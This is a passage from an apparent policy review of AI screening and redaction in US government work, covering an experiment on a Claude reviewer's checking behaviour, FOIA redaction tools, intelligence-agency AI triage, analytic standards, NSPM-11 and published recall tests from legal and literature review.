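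Lijo then tested the idea on an AI reviewer instead of people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs that each gave nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs, such as a number from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' statements one at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours. With those values, checking the whole brief saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs have an error.

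When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always checked either everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above, it always checked every line. The formula predicts a gradual increase.

In the main test, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%:

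| 40 drafts, true error rate 30% | Told 30% | Told 3% | Told 3%, with a warning that the figure was unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lookups, out of 9 | about 9 | about 2 | about 2 |
| Briefs that went out with a wrong figure | 0% | 22.5% | 17.5% |

With the false figure, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused errors worth 135 minutes. Whenever it looked at a line that showed the figure was wrong, it made the correction, so all of the harm came from not looking at those lines. The warning hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with a warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified but checked nothing.

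The reviewer was right to skip the check given what it had been told, but that information was wrong. At a 3% error rate, leaving a brief unchecked loses 18 minutes on average, while a full check takes 27. The result is relevant to HHS because its analysts can read that the system's error rate is below 5%. If that figure is accurate for lists of names but too low for emails, analysts who believe it will check the emails too little, and warning them to stay alert may not help much.

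The study is small, covers one model and uses planted errors. People may respond differently from the model because they get bored and are seldom told the exact penalty for each mistake. Experiments on how much people defer to machine advice are a better guide to what analysts will do.

Checking sometimes wastes time and money. In another part of the study, a cheaper Claude model drafted the briefs and Sonnet reviewed them, which cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write them alone. Neither arrangement produced any errors. But it takes a large audit to show that checking is unnecessary. Someone has to check about 350 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

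### MITRE's FOIA Assistant

The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the government, built the FOIA Assistant with input from the people who use it. Branting and colleagues interviewed three FOIA experts from one federal agency, with a combined 29 years of experience, and had them explain each redaction in a real record. The experts then ranked possible features and sketched the tool's screens in workshops.

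The experts' decisions depended on information outside the text, such as who had asked for the record and whether it concerned an open investigation. They also followed many small rules. For example, they blacked out a person's title along with the name but left the domain of a personal email address visible, and they didn't treat every address as private. They wanted software to help them notice sensitive material so that they could use their professional judgment better, not software that seemed to automate that judgment.

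The resulting tool highlights suggested redactions in red for personal details and blue for deliberative language. The analyst accepts, rejects or ignores each one, and can draw a box around text that the software missed. A "Redact All" button accepts every suggestion in the current list. After a search for one phone number, this saves the analyst from accepting each match separately. On an unfiltered list, the button would accept all the suggestions at once, and the record would still show that a person had made the decision.

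To teach the software to spot deliberative language, the MITRE team labeled sentences from Clinton White House files. They labeled "You could also announce that you will expand AmeriCorps" as deliberative, but not a note that someone had spoken to an official about a proposal's status. The team counted a sentence only if it was deliberative when read alone, which makes classification easier but ignores context that can determine whether the law exempts a passage. For example, a factual paragraph can be exempt because the line above it reads "The president could:". A strongly worded opinion in a letter from an advocacy group is not exempt, because the privilege covers only communications within the executive branch.

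The best of three classifiers, a small version of Google's BERT, had a median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 0.72 to 0.80 across the team's tests. The team left out one batch of files because only 8% of its sentences were deliberative, compared with about a third in the rest. This makes the tool look more useful than it might be in practice, because real files may well resemble the excluded batch. If recall and specificity were both 76%, about 60% of the suggested redactions would be correct when a third of sentences were deliberative. When only 8% were, about 22% would be correct, and an analyst who accepted every suggestion would redact nearly four public sentences for each exempt one.

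Branting and colleagues conclude that such a system can improve analysts' speed, accuracy and consistency, but they didn't measure them. They leave that to future work and point to a 2020 study by McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, in which a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.7 made human reviewers faster and more accurate on a similar task. That result is encouraging, and it is better evidence than how many pages a machine can process per hour. The study still needs to be repeated with FOIA analysts, whose main difficulty is applying a legal test.

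Language models can read a whole document, which should help with context. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) tests ways of instructing them to recognize the deliberative privilege, using models that an agency can run on its own machines. Choosing a stronger model may not be enough. In *RedacBench* (2026), a test of eleven language models, simple masking of sensitive text seemed to have reached a limit, with little difference between models. Masking can fail because a reader may still identify a redacted person from a job title or a date. Analysts who know the subject can spot such clues, but this takes time.

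### Homeland Security's plan and the risk of more secrecy

The Department of Homeland Security receives more FOIA requests than HHS and has lost more of its staff. One of its agencies, Customs and Border Protection, planned in 2026 to have Google's AI tools recommend redactions for employees to review. Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* describes documents, found by The Washington Post, in which the department expected to use AI on more than 10% of its requests, or 100,000 to 140,000, by the end of September. The documents include a prediction of much shorter processing times but no estimate of the hours saved.

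FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* reports that the department received more than a million requests in fiscal 2025, processed nearly as many, and ended the year with 245,572 still pending. A record that arrives two years late may be useless to a journalist or to someone with a hearing next month, so a prompt response with a few needless redactions could do less harm than a perfect but late one.

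Critics expect AI to redact too much. A FOIA expert at the University of Florida told the Post that AI redaction would be "a very powerful tool for secrecy." Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who shares the National Security Archive's worry about training on past decisions, told FedScoop that automation "almost guarantees" that the department will over-redact.

That goes too far for a system that follows written criteria instead of learning from old decisions, and the department has not said which kind it will use. A well-designed tool might even propose fewer redactions than a nervous official would, but the people reviewing its suggestions have good reason to be nervous. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the department's leaders fired a Customs and Border Protection FOIA official for authorizing the lawful release of a document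 about a surveillance app. This account comes from a group that campaigns against government secrecy. If it is accurate, reviewers at the agency know that releasing too much can get them fired, while withholding too much usually leads to nothing worse than an appeal. They will tend to accept doubtful redactions, whatever the software's error rate.

Outside checks on the software may also be weak. FedScoop reports that the department lists its planned redaction tool as not "high-impact," which exempts it from some federal risk-management requirements. Customs and Border Protection also uses RelativityOne, a document-review platform. The department's AI inventory describes it as a knowledge retrieval system, but a 2024 privacy document states that it can learn from reviewers and then "independently" mark records as relevant or not. Wrongly marking a record irrelevant is worse for the requester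 than redacting it, because the requester sees no sign that the record exists.

The plan also can't make up for the people who have left. OGIS counts 787 full-time FOIA staff at the department in fiscal 2024 and 548 a year later. At 1,800 working hours each, those 548 people had about an hour for each request they processed. If AI handled 100,000 to 140,000 average requests with no human checking, it would do the work of 56 to 78 people, but the department has lost 239. The requests the department chooses for AI may take longer than average, which would raise the saving, but human review would lower it. Kunkler points out that short-staffed offices under pressure to be efficient will struggle to check the AI's work carefully.

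## AI triage at the CIA, the NSA and the US security clearance agency

HHS published page counts and running times for its redaction pilot. US intelligence agencies have published nothing comparable about the tools that sort their material, so outsiders know those tools mainly from speeches and conference panels, where officials tend to mix what AI does now with what they expect it to do.

### What runs now and what officials expect

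Michael Ellis, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), described the agency's AI plans in a speech on April 9, 2026. He said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, reports that the CIA was testing 300 projects in areas such as data processing and translation. Neither figure shows how many tools analysts use every day.

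Accounts of the speech also differ on the AI-generated report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement, while Defense One reports only that AI generated it. Neither article identifies the report's subject or readers, or mentions whether an analyst checked it before it went out. The subject matters because an assessment of a foreign leader's intentions would be a much larger achievement than a digest of foreign newspapers.

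The "coworkers" in Ellis's speech are still a plan. They would be built into the software that analysts use, where they would sort incoming material and flag trends for a person to review. They would also help draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Semafor reports that the CIA expects to have them in all its analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

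The CIA's OSIRIS tool uses language models to summarize public material such as news, and analysts can ask it questions through a chatbot, according to *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, a June 2026 commentary in The Cipher Brief.

The same commentary describes an NSA language program that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. The agency's newer tools seem to be at an earlier stage. In September 2026, Imbordino said that the agency was looking at how AI could let it triage much more material, and that the faster analysis would come in the near future. The NSA is also reorganizing around several mission centers, one of them for AI, which should be fully operational in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace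 AI*.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates people who need access to classified information and vets companies that want to work with the military and intelligence agencies. Mark Nehmer, one of its analytics chiefs, told a conference in June 2026 that AI can reduce parts of the process from "months to hours." In Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, he describes an ongoing effort in which the agency is "trying to use AI" to make "little tiny decisions" and bring them to a person with a package of evidence, though he didn't name the systems.

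### Three claims about speed

| | Claim | Comparison offered |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, April 2026 | Teams of AI agents will increase the speed and scale of intelligence work within a decade | None |
| Clearance agency, June 2026 | AI can cut parts of vetting from "months to hours" | "Months," for parts that Nehmer did not identify |
| NSA, September 2026 | Analysts will soon evaluate scattered information "much more quickly" | Current methods, which can take days or weeks |

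In the published accounts, no official supported any of these claims with a measured time, a number of cases or an error rate. The claims are forecasts or descriptions of what is possible. The wording "is taking" in the clearance story's headline is stronger than what Nehmer said.

His claim is the most specific and the easiest to misread, because it seems to concern elapsed time, which can fall a great deal without saving much labor. A background check that takes four months may involve ten hours of work and sit in queues the rest of the time. If software clears the queues, the applicant gets a decision nearly four months sooner, but the agency saves at most ten hours, minus the time its staff spend checking the output. The claim also covers only parts of the process, so the whole investigation would speed up by less.

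High accuracy on each decision can also overstate the accuracy of a whole package, because errors accumulate. If a package rests on 20 decisions, each right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, only about 67% of packages would be free of mistakes. Nehmer expects his agency to process some 43,000 clearance requests a year, so more than 14,000 packages would contain at least one error. Many of those errors would be harmless, such as a wrong date for an old address.

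The review workload, at least, looks manageable. At an hour per package, 43,000 packages would occupy about 24 full-time analysts, a far lighter load than the State Department faces with its cables. But the analysts' ability to catch errors in that hour depends on what the package contains. Nehmer wants it to show a senior analyst that the machine reached "exactly the conclusion" the analyst would have reached. Evidence chosen to support a conclusion makes a wrong one harder to spot, and the analyst can't see records that the software failed to include. The package would be easier to check if it also listed the evidence against its conclusion and the databases that returned nothing.

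Slow review also limits the gains at the CIA and the NSA, according to The Cipher Brief. AI may find a connection between reports in seconds, but the analyst may then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, someone to validate the sources and a manager to approve the text.

In the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe says that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months and has made nearly 400 in that time. He didn't say whether the six months include the assessment. Getting better tools sooner could help analysts a lot, but these figures don't measure how well the tools find what matters.

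### What outsiders can't check

The State Department released enough counts for outsiders to estimate what its cable model missed, but the intelligence agencies have released no such counts for the tools their officials described. Researchers who want to measure the accuracy of threat-report triage therefore have to test it on public material.

Some of the secrecy is sensible. If the NSA published the kinds of messages its tools miss, its targets would start writing them. An overall recall figure for a set of old, declassified intercepts would probably reveal much less. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies are withholding such figures or never measured them.

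The inspectors general of the NSA and the Department of Defense completed a joint evaluation of how the NSA was integrating AI, according to a lawsuit that the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, filed to obtain this and other records. The ACLU had requested the records in March 2024, and the agencies had released none of them when it sued the following month. People with the right clearances, including members of the congressional intelligence committees, can ask for such evaluations, so the tools may still be supervised, but the public can't verify this.

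### Machines sort and draft, people decide

CIA and NSA officials agree that AI should not replace human judgment. Ellis said that the CIA's AI coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts." Ratcliffe wants the agency to take "smart risks" with AI but insists that only people can decide which path to follow. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the models' output will always require a human to "double-, triple-check," according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He was talking about checking for compliance with the law, not for whether the tool missed something.

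British officials describe the purpose in similar terms. The foreword to CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, says that AI is not new to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It describes AI as a way to find new insights and give analysts quick access to far more data.

In practice, the line between AI triage and human judgment may already be less clear. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products now reach senior US policymakers with minimal human involvement, though it doesn't say which ones. Ellis's own list also includes drafting key judgments, the part of an assessment that states its main conclusions. An analyst who edits an AI-drafted judgment still decides what goes out, but starts from the AI's answer.

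Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, raises this worry in a research note published in the CIA's journal in June 2026. In her account, older tools mostly changed what went into analysis, through new sensors, more data and faster computers, while people still did the reasoning. She does not object to using AI to filter large datasets or translate foreign reporting. But in her view, generative AI becomes "a co-author of analytic reasoning" because it also proposes hypotheses, summarizes and builds arguments. It influences how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider before they make any judgments.

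Colleagues influence each other in the same way, but a single model can influence every discussion across a whole agency, with the same tendencies each time. Pfaff expects analysts to give too much weight to fluent text, to accept it uncritically when they are short of time, and to drift toward mainstream interpretations. Junior analysts may have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them judgment.

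She makes five recommendations:

1. *Show what the AI contributed.* Products should separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts that produced them.
2. *Protect human methods.* Agencies should emphasize or require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and other structured techniques.
3. *Avoid a single way of thinking.* Analysts should use several AI models together with human judgment, so that they don't all converge on the same conclusion.
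4. *Train analysts in AI.* They should learn about invented facts, bias and overconfidence, and treat the output as something to evaluate.
5. *Audit the results.* Agencies should keep logs, validate output and review cases in which AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

The fourth has the widest support. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues for such training at length. The RAND study for the Air Force by Warren and colleagues adds that analysts can lose skills they stop using, and suggests building practice datasets to help them keep recognizing useful data on their own. It also warns of tool fatigue and advises units to pick a few AI tools that fit existing workflows. That advice is in tension with Pfaff's recommendation to use several models, which would add work for people already short of time.

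The audit will be of little use for screening unless the logs also keep the scores of items the system did not flag. Without those scores, reviews of known mistakes will seldom turn up a report that nobody saw.

### When filtering becomes framing

Pfaff treats filtering and framing as separate activities, but they can overlap. Suppose an archive holds 100 relevant reports on troop movements near a border. Half point to an exercise and half to a coming attack. Two hypothetical systems both have a recall of 70%:

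| | Exercise reports found | Attack reports found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70 |
| System B | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 |

An analyst using System A sees evenly balanced evidence. With System B, the same analyst sees nearly twice as much evidence for an exercise as for an attack, and could read every flagged report perfectly and still lean toward the wrong conclusion. This might happen if System B was trained on years of reports about routine exercises and the reports pointing to an attack used unfamiliar words. Neither system wrote any text or proposed a hypothesis, but System B's filtering still framed the evidence because it missed more of the reports pointing to an attack.

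A single recall figure can't show this. Someone would first have to write down the explanations, and the office would then have to sample the discarded reports and calculate recall separately for each explanation.

Screening criteria can also slant the results. When an analyst asks a language model what to look for, instead of choosing a criterion such as fuel deliveries to the border, the model's suggestions frame the question. OSINT Combine's *Leveraging AI Triage in OSINT*, a vendor's guide to working with public data, warns of "the AI quietly shaping the criteria to its own framing" when users let it brainstorm unchecked. The vendor sells to this market and has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

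A flagged trend also carries more interpretation than a flagged document, because a person or system has decided that certain reports belong together. A reader may need to look through dozens of reports, including some the system left out, before disagreeing with a trend, whereas one page can be enough to disagree with a flagged document. Ellis's coworkers would flag trends, so they would do some framing even if they never drafted a judgment.

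But people framed problems badly long before language models. Analysts used no AI in the 2002 estimate that wrongly credited Iraq with programs for weapons of mass destruction, and an analyst's keyword search can leave out contrary evidence just as System B does. Pfaff underrates how much older filters already steered analysts when she calls generative AI the first cognitive technology. Her argument about scale is stronger, since a slanted model could affect every desk that uses it rather than just the one where an analyst ran a bad search.

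Her note includes no experiment or case in which analysts using AI reached worse judgments. It relies on theories of how people think with tools and with each other. Its claim that AI cannot think is based partly on language models' own answers to the question, which are weak evidence. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that claim, because System B misleads the analyst whether or not it thinks. Experiments with military personnel are a better source on how readily people adopt a machine's view.

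Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), two CIA AI strategists and a retired colleague, are more hopeful. In *Emergent Intelligence*, published in the same journal, they see enough early promise to justify starting research now, but acknowledge that their ideas depend on substantial advances.

### What the analytic standards ask of a flagged item

US intelligence analysts already work under rules meant to prevent a repeat of the errors in the Iraq estimate. Congress called for the rules in 2004, and they first appeared in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments, requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards for analysts' methods, known as tradecraft. The standards on sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives matter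 most for screening.

Analysts should identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality, such as age, access, bias or possible deception. Under a companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements*, they take the description of an intelligence source from the source document itself. A machine's flag therefore can't serve as a source, and the analyst has to open, judge and cite the flagged report.

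It is less clear whether the analyst should also mention the use of AI. McMahon (2024) points out in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that the directive doesn't explicitly address technology. McMahon, a government intelligence analyst who wrote the paper at Harvard, thinks the word "methodologies" is broad enough to cover a note on AI use. But analysts may not know that AI selected the material in front of them, since software now sorts so much of it before they search.

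On uncertainty, the directive fixes what words of likelihood mean:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Unlike these terms, which describe events, a screening score describes a document. If a system gives a report a 0.93 chance of being relevant to a missile test, that does not mean the test is "very likely," because the report might be a reliable source's denial that any test will take place.

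Recall affects the wording most when a search finds nothing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a country has a hidden program, and that if it does, exactly one report in the archive gives it away. The search turns up nothing, and the analyst would have recognized the report. With *p* as the starting probability and *r* as the system's recall, the chance that the program exists is now

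*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*).

If the system's recall is 95%, the chance falls to 4.8%, or "almost no chance." At 80% recall it is 16.7%, or "very unlikely," and at 60% it is 28.6%, or "unlikely." An analyst who doesn't know the system's recall can't tell which of the three phrases to use.

The directive also requires analysts to state their confidence in the basis for a judgment, and forbids putting a confidence level in the same sentence as a likelihood. It doesn't define the confidence levels, and a research brief from the National Intelligence University (NIU) reports that agencies have therefore applied them inconsistently. Machine flags will make the levels harder to apply. NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026) describes a University of Virginia conference where Wayne McCool, a former intelligence executive, expected AI to help with confidence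 levels if experts integrate it properly. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame was more doubtful, because AI tools can't yet properly explain their reasoning. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher on AI governance, added that models tend not to indicate when they lack an answer.

Analysts must separate what a source reported from what they assume or conclude. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. Software that summarizes this as "drove evasively" replaces the facts with a conclusion. McMahon wants tools to quote the original facts, cite the document, and give any interpretation separately with a source for it, so that readers can consider other explanations, such as that the driver was lost.

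The directive asks analysts to identify and assess alternative explanations whenever they are plausible, and lost drivers are one such explanation. An analyst can do this honestly with System B's reports and still underrate the possibility of an attack, because half the evidence for it never reached the analyst. To meet the standard after machine screening, the analyst should run a separate search for each explanation, including the ones that look wrong, which takes more of the hours that screening was supposed to free. But the requirement to use all available sources favors screening, because most of the material goes unread without it.

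McMahon proposes adding a paragraph to the directive that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He limits this requirement to assessments and excludes the mass of data that AI has already processed. This keeps the rule workable, but it exempts the stage at which System B causes harm.

### NSPM-11 on testing and responsibility

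The directive governs what analysts write, while the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets rules for the AI systems themselves. The memorandum, which President Trump issued on June 5, 2026, directs defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial and open-source models, make sure the systems work, and keep officials accountable for their use. It replaces NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject.

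Several changes affect screening directly. Agencies had 120 days to start sharing data and models for common missions, develop a training curriculum on what AI can and can't do, and update their purchasing so that staff can quickly get the most advanced models from several vendors. Contracts or other means must ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A silent model change like the one that lowered recall in Kataoka and colleagues' tests would be harder to make under such a contract, at least if someone at the agency reran the tests before approving the change.

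Agencies must test, evaluate, validate and verify their systems. The NSA's director, acting for the Department of War, and the Director of National Intelligence had until early October to submit standard methods for doing so. The government will publish these methods only "where appropriate." The memorandum also calls for a test range, if Congress provides the money. It sets no minimum for recall or any other measure. It defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions," so someone still has to decide what a triage tool is required to find. A tool that misses four in ten relevant reports could count as reliable if it is only required to find 60% of them.

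Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for ensuring that AI use respects free speech, privacy and the law, and doesn't embed ideological bias. But no clause requires a person to read an AI system's output before it reaches a policymaker, or to check what the system discarded. A classified annex or internal agency guidance may require both without the public knowing.

The administration presents the memorandum as both faster and safer. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says the Biden version burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

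Two former officials give the new memorandum a more measured welcome in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, explains that the Biden administration ran voluntary testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body, while the memorandum brings testing inside the national security agencies. He likes the standard but warns that it is only as good as the means to verify it. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change in the text and doubts whether people will trust the Trump White House to carry out its accountability provisions.

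In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that NSPM-11 lacks the safeguards in the framework that accompanied NSM-25. That framework banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for high-impact uses and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC also notes that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of American citizens, although the law also protects noncitizens in the United States.

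EPIC and Horowitz can both be right, since the principles changed less than the detailed rules, which matter more for a triage tool. NSPM-11 ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, by early September, and called for it to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. If that policy requires agencies to check samples of what their tools discard, it would protect analysts from biased filtering better than a general promise that humans remain in charge.

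## Tests of AI screening against known answers

Literature reviews and legal document searches offer the best public tests of screening because, unlike intelligence work, they often leave a public record of which documents were relevant. Researchers doing a literature review read in full the papers that pass a first screening and record which ones qualify. Lawyers in a large lawsuit must hand over every company document that the other side's request covers, and a senior lawyer can settle doubtful cases. Both processes produce an answer set, a collection in which people have already identified the relevant documents. Anyone with access to it can run a screening system on the same collection and count the relevant documents it misses.

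The methods of measurement also apply to intelligence work, and many of the same mistakes occur there. A model that misreads a vague criterion when screening abstracts will also misread one when screening cables, and reviewers in every field disagree about which documents are relevant.

The percentages don't carry over to intelligence work. In the answer set that Figalová and colleagues used, 28% of the records were relevant, compared with one image in 1,000 in RAND's example. Researchers write abstracts so that readers will find their work, while people under surveillance may choose their words to avoid notice. A model may also have seen published papers during training, but it can't have seen new intercepts. These differences probably make the public tests easier than the work of an intelligence desk.

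### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested an IBM keyword search system on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that lawyers needed to defend a company in a large lawsuit. The two lead lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches and sent back copies of what they found. The lawyers rated each document and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. Work on a request ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

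On the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, the searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, with a range from 3% to 79%. Precision averaged 79%, so about four in five of the documents the lawyers saw were relevant. This helps explain their confidence, since they could not see the relevant documents that the searches had missed. When a lawyer repeated five of the requests at the terminal, average recall was 15%, against 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be chance.

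Blair and Maron blamed keyword search, which works only if the searcher can foresee the words that appear in relevant documents. Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on search, replied that the searchers could have found more by broadening their queries and accepting more false hits. He may have been right, but the lawyers believed they had already found more than 75% of the relevant documents, so they had no reason to try.

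Better software that can match synonyms doesn't prevent this overconfidence. In a later experiment, most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7% (reported in Grossman and Cormack, 2011, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*).

### Machine-assisted review against reading everything

Many lawyers drew the opposite lesson and trusted only reviews in which a person read every document. Grossman and Cormack, who later ran the opioid test, set out to show that they were wrong to do so. They took results from a 2009 competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which used 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. The organizers wrote seven mock legal requests, on subjects from shredding evidence to fantasy football.

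Grossman and Cormack looked at two teams that together had handled five of the requests: H5, a legal search company, and Cormack's own group at the University of Waterloo. The Waterloo team first searched interactively and judged about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each. It used those judgments to train a classifier it had originally built to catch spam, then read the highest-scoring documents at three seconds each while the classifier kept learning. Its four requests took 118 hours in total. Reading the full collection, even at three seconds a document, would have taken about 700 hours per request.

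Across the five requests, the machine-assisted teams averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, although people had read only 0.5% to 4.1% of the collection. For comparison, Grossman and Cormack estimated how the law students and lawyers who judged samples for the organizers would have done on the whole collection. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, recall was similar, but the machine-assisted teams had far higher precision. The manual reviewers missed 20% to 75% of the relevant documents and the machine-assisted teams 13% to 33%, so the manual reviewers seem to have kept up on some requests and fallen well short on others. JD Supra reports that only 4% of the manual reviewers' misses involved documents whose relevance was open to argument.

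The comparison has weaknesses. One of the two researchers had helped build a system under test. The comparison also covers only two successful teams, so it shows what machine-assisted review can achieve but not how well it usually performs. Finally, the answer set began as the manual reviewers' judgments, which a senior lawyer corrected only when a competing team appealed. A mistake made by both the manual reviewers and the teams was therefore counted as correct.

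Changing the answers a test treats as correct can affect its results more than changing the screening method. In a study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, which Grossman and Cormack reanalyzed, two teams of professional reviewers read the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. The teams agreed on only 28% of the documents that either team called relevant. One team's recall was 77% when a senior lawyer settled the disagreements, but 49% when the same decisions were measured against the documents the company had originally handed over.

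An intelligence agency that builds a private answer set will face the same difficulty. It should have at least two people judge part of the set independently, and publish or at least record how often they disagree, because a tool's score isn't meaningful if it is much higher than their rate of agreement.

### People and models on the same 1,131 records

Figalová and colleagues ran one of the more realistic recent tests as part of a review of research on how people interpret each other's gaze. The subject is hard to screen because many papers that mention eye tracking have nothing to do with the social meaning of gaze. The lead reviewer sorted all 1,131 records. Four trained students divided the same records among themselves, and the team then screened the set in seven model runs in March 2026. The table gives the main results, with recall measured against 316 papers that qualified for the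 review after a full reading.

| Screener | Records kept for full reading | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 42.2% | 82.9% |
| Student team | 45.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, about 100 records at a time | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3, about 100 at a time | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 100 at a time | 56.7% | 83.9% |

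GPT-5.4 did as well as a trained person when it received the records in batches. When it received the whole file at once, its recall was 16 points lower, a larger gap than between any two of the models on batches. The team tried too few combinations to prove that batch size caused the drop, but an analyst who pastes a thousand reports into a chat window should at least test smaller batches.

No screener working alone found more than 84%, but pairs did much better when a paper was kept if either screener chose it. The lead reviewer and the students together found 310 of the 316. The lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 found 307 and left almost the same number of papers to read in full. The students spent 27 hours screening, while running the model took 12 to 24 minutes of a person's time. For most offices, saving about 27 hours would be well worth missing three more papers out of 316.

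But the second screener has to make different mistakes from the first. The students and GPT-5.4 together found only 296, and two runs of GPT-5.4 found 276.

All the recall figures are probably somewhat too high. A paper could join the 316 only if at least one of four screeners had kept it: the lead reviewer, the students, the first GPT-5.4 run or Gemini 3 in batches. Nobody read the full text of the 209 records that all four rejected. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of those, and a second look found two that could not safely be ruled out from the abstract. The lead reviewer also made every final decision alone, which may have favored her own earlier choices, including six qualifying papers that no other screener found.

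### Relevant papers that two people had missed

Models can also catch people's mistakes. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, examined every disagreement between models and human screeners in six software engineering reviews, covering 1,044 papers. In one review, on time pressure, two people had independently rejected a paper mainly about time pressure and improvisation in a software team. Both models flagged it, and the people changed their minds.

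By the team's count, people had overlooked a relevant paper in only four of about 108 disagreements. Most of the others came from model errors or unclear criteria. In a review of women in open-source software, one model kept a study of diabetes care because it mentioned open-source software for insulin delivery. Another model rejected a study at Volvo Trucks on the grounds that Volvo isn't in the software industry.

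Finding four relevant papers is still worth rereading 108 abstracts, which would take a couple of hours at the pace of Figalová's screeners. An office could run a model over documents that its analysts have already rejected and reread only those the model selects. This procedure can't find a document that both the analyst and the model rejected, a limitation it shares with the State Department's cable review.

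The way an office combines models can greatly change how many papers they flag. In one set of 445 papers, a human judge identified 33 as studies conducted in the software industry. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim of relevance to industry. Flagging every paper accepted by either Gemini or GPT-4.1 mini would have produced 228 papers. The team added a third model and flagged only the papers that all three accepted, which cut the number to 43.

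Mäntylä and colleagues also recommend asking the model about each criterion separately and combining the answers with ordinary code. In the time-pressure review, a paper had to meet only one of two criteria, but the models sometimes rejected papers that met only one. Asking about the criteria separately revealed four relevant papers that the models had wrongly rejected. The team has not yet tested its recommendations on new reviews, and the two main models it used date from 2025.

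### Choosing a model by what a miss costs

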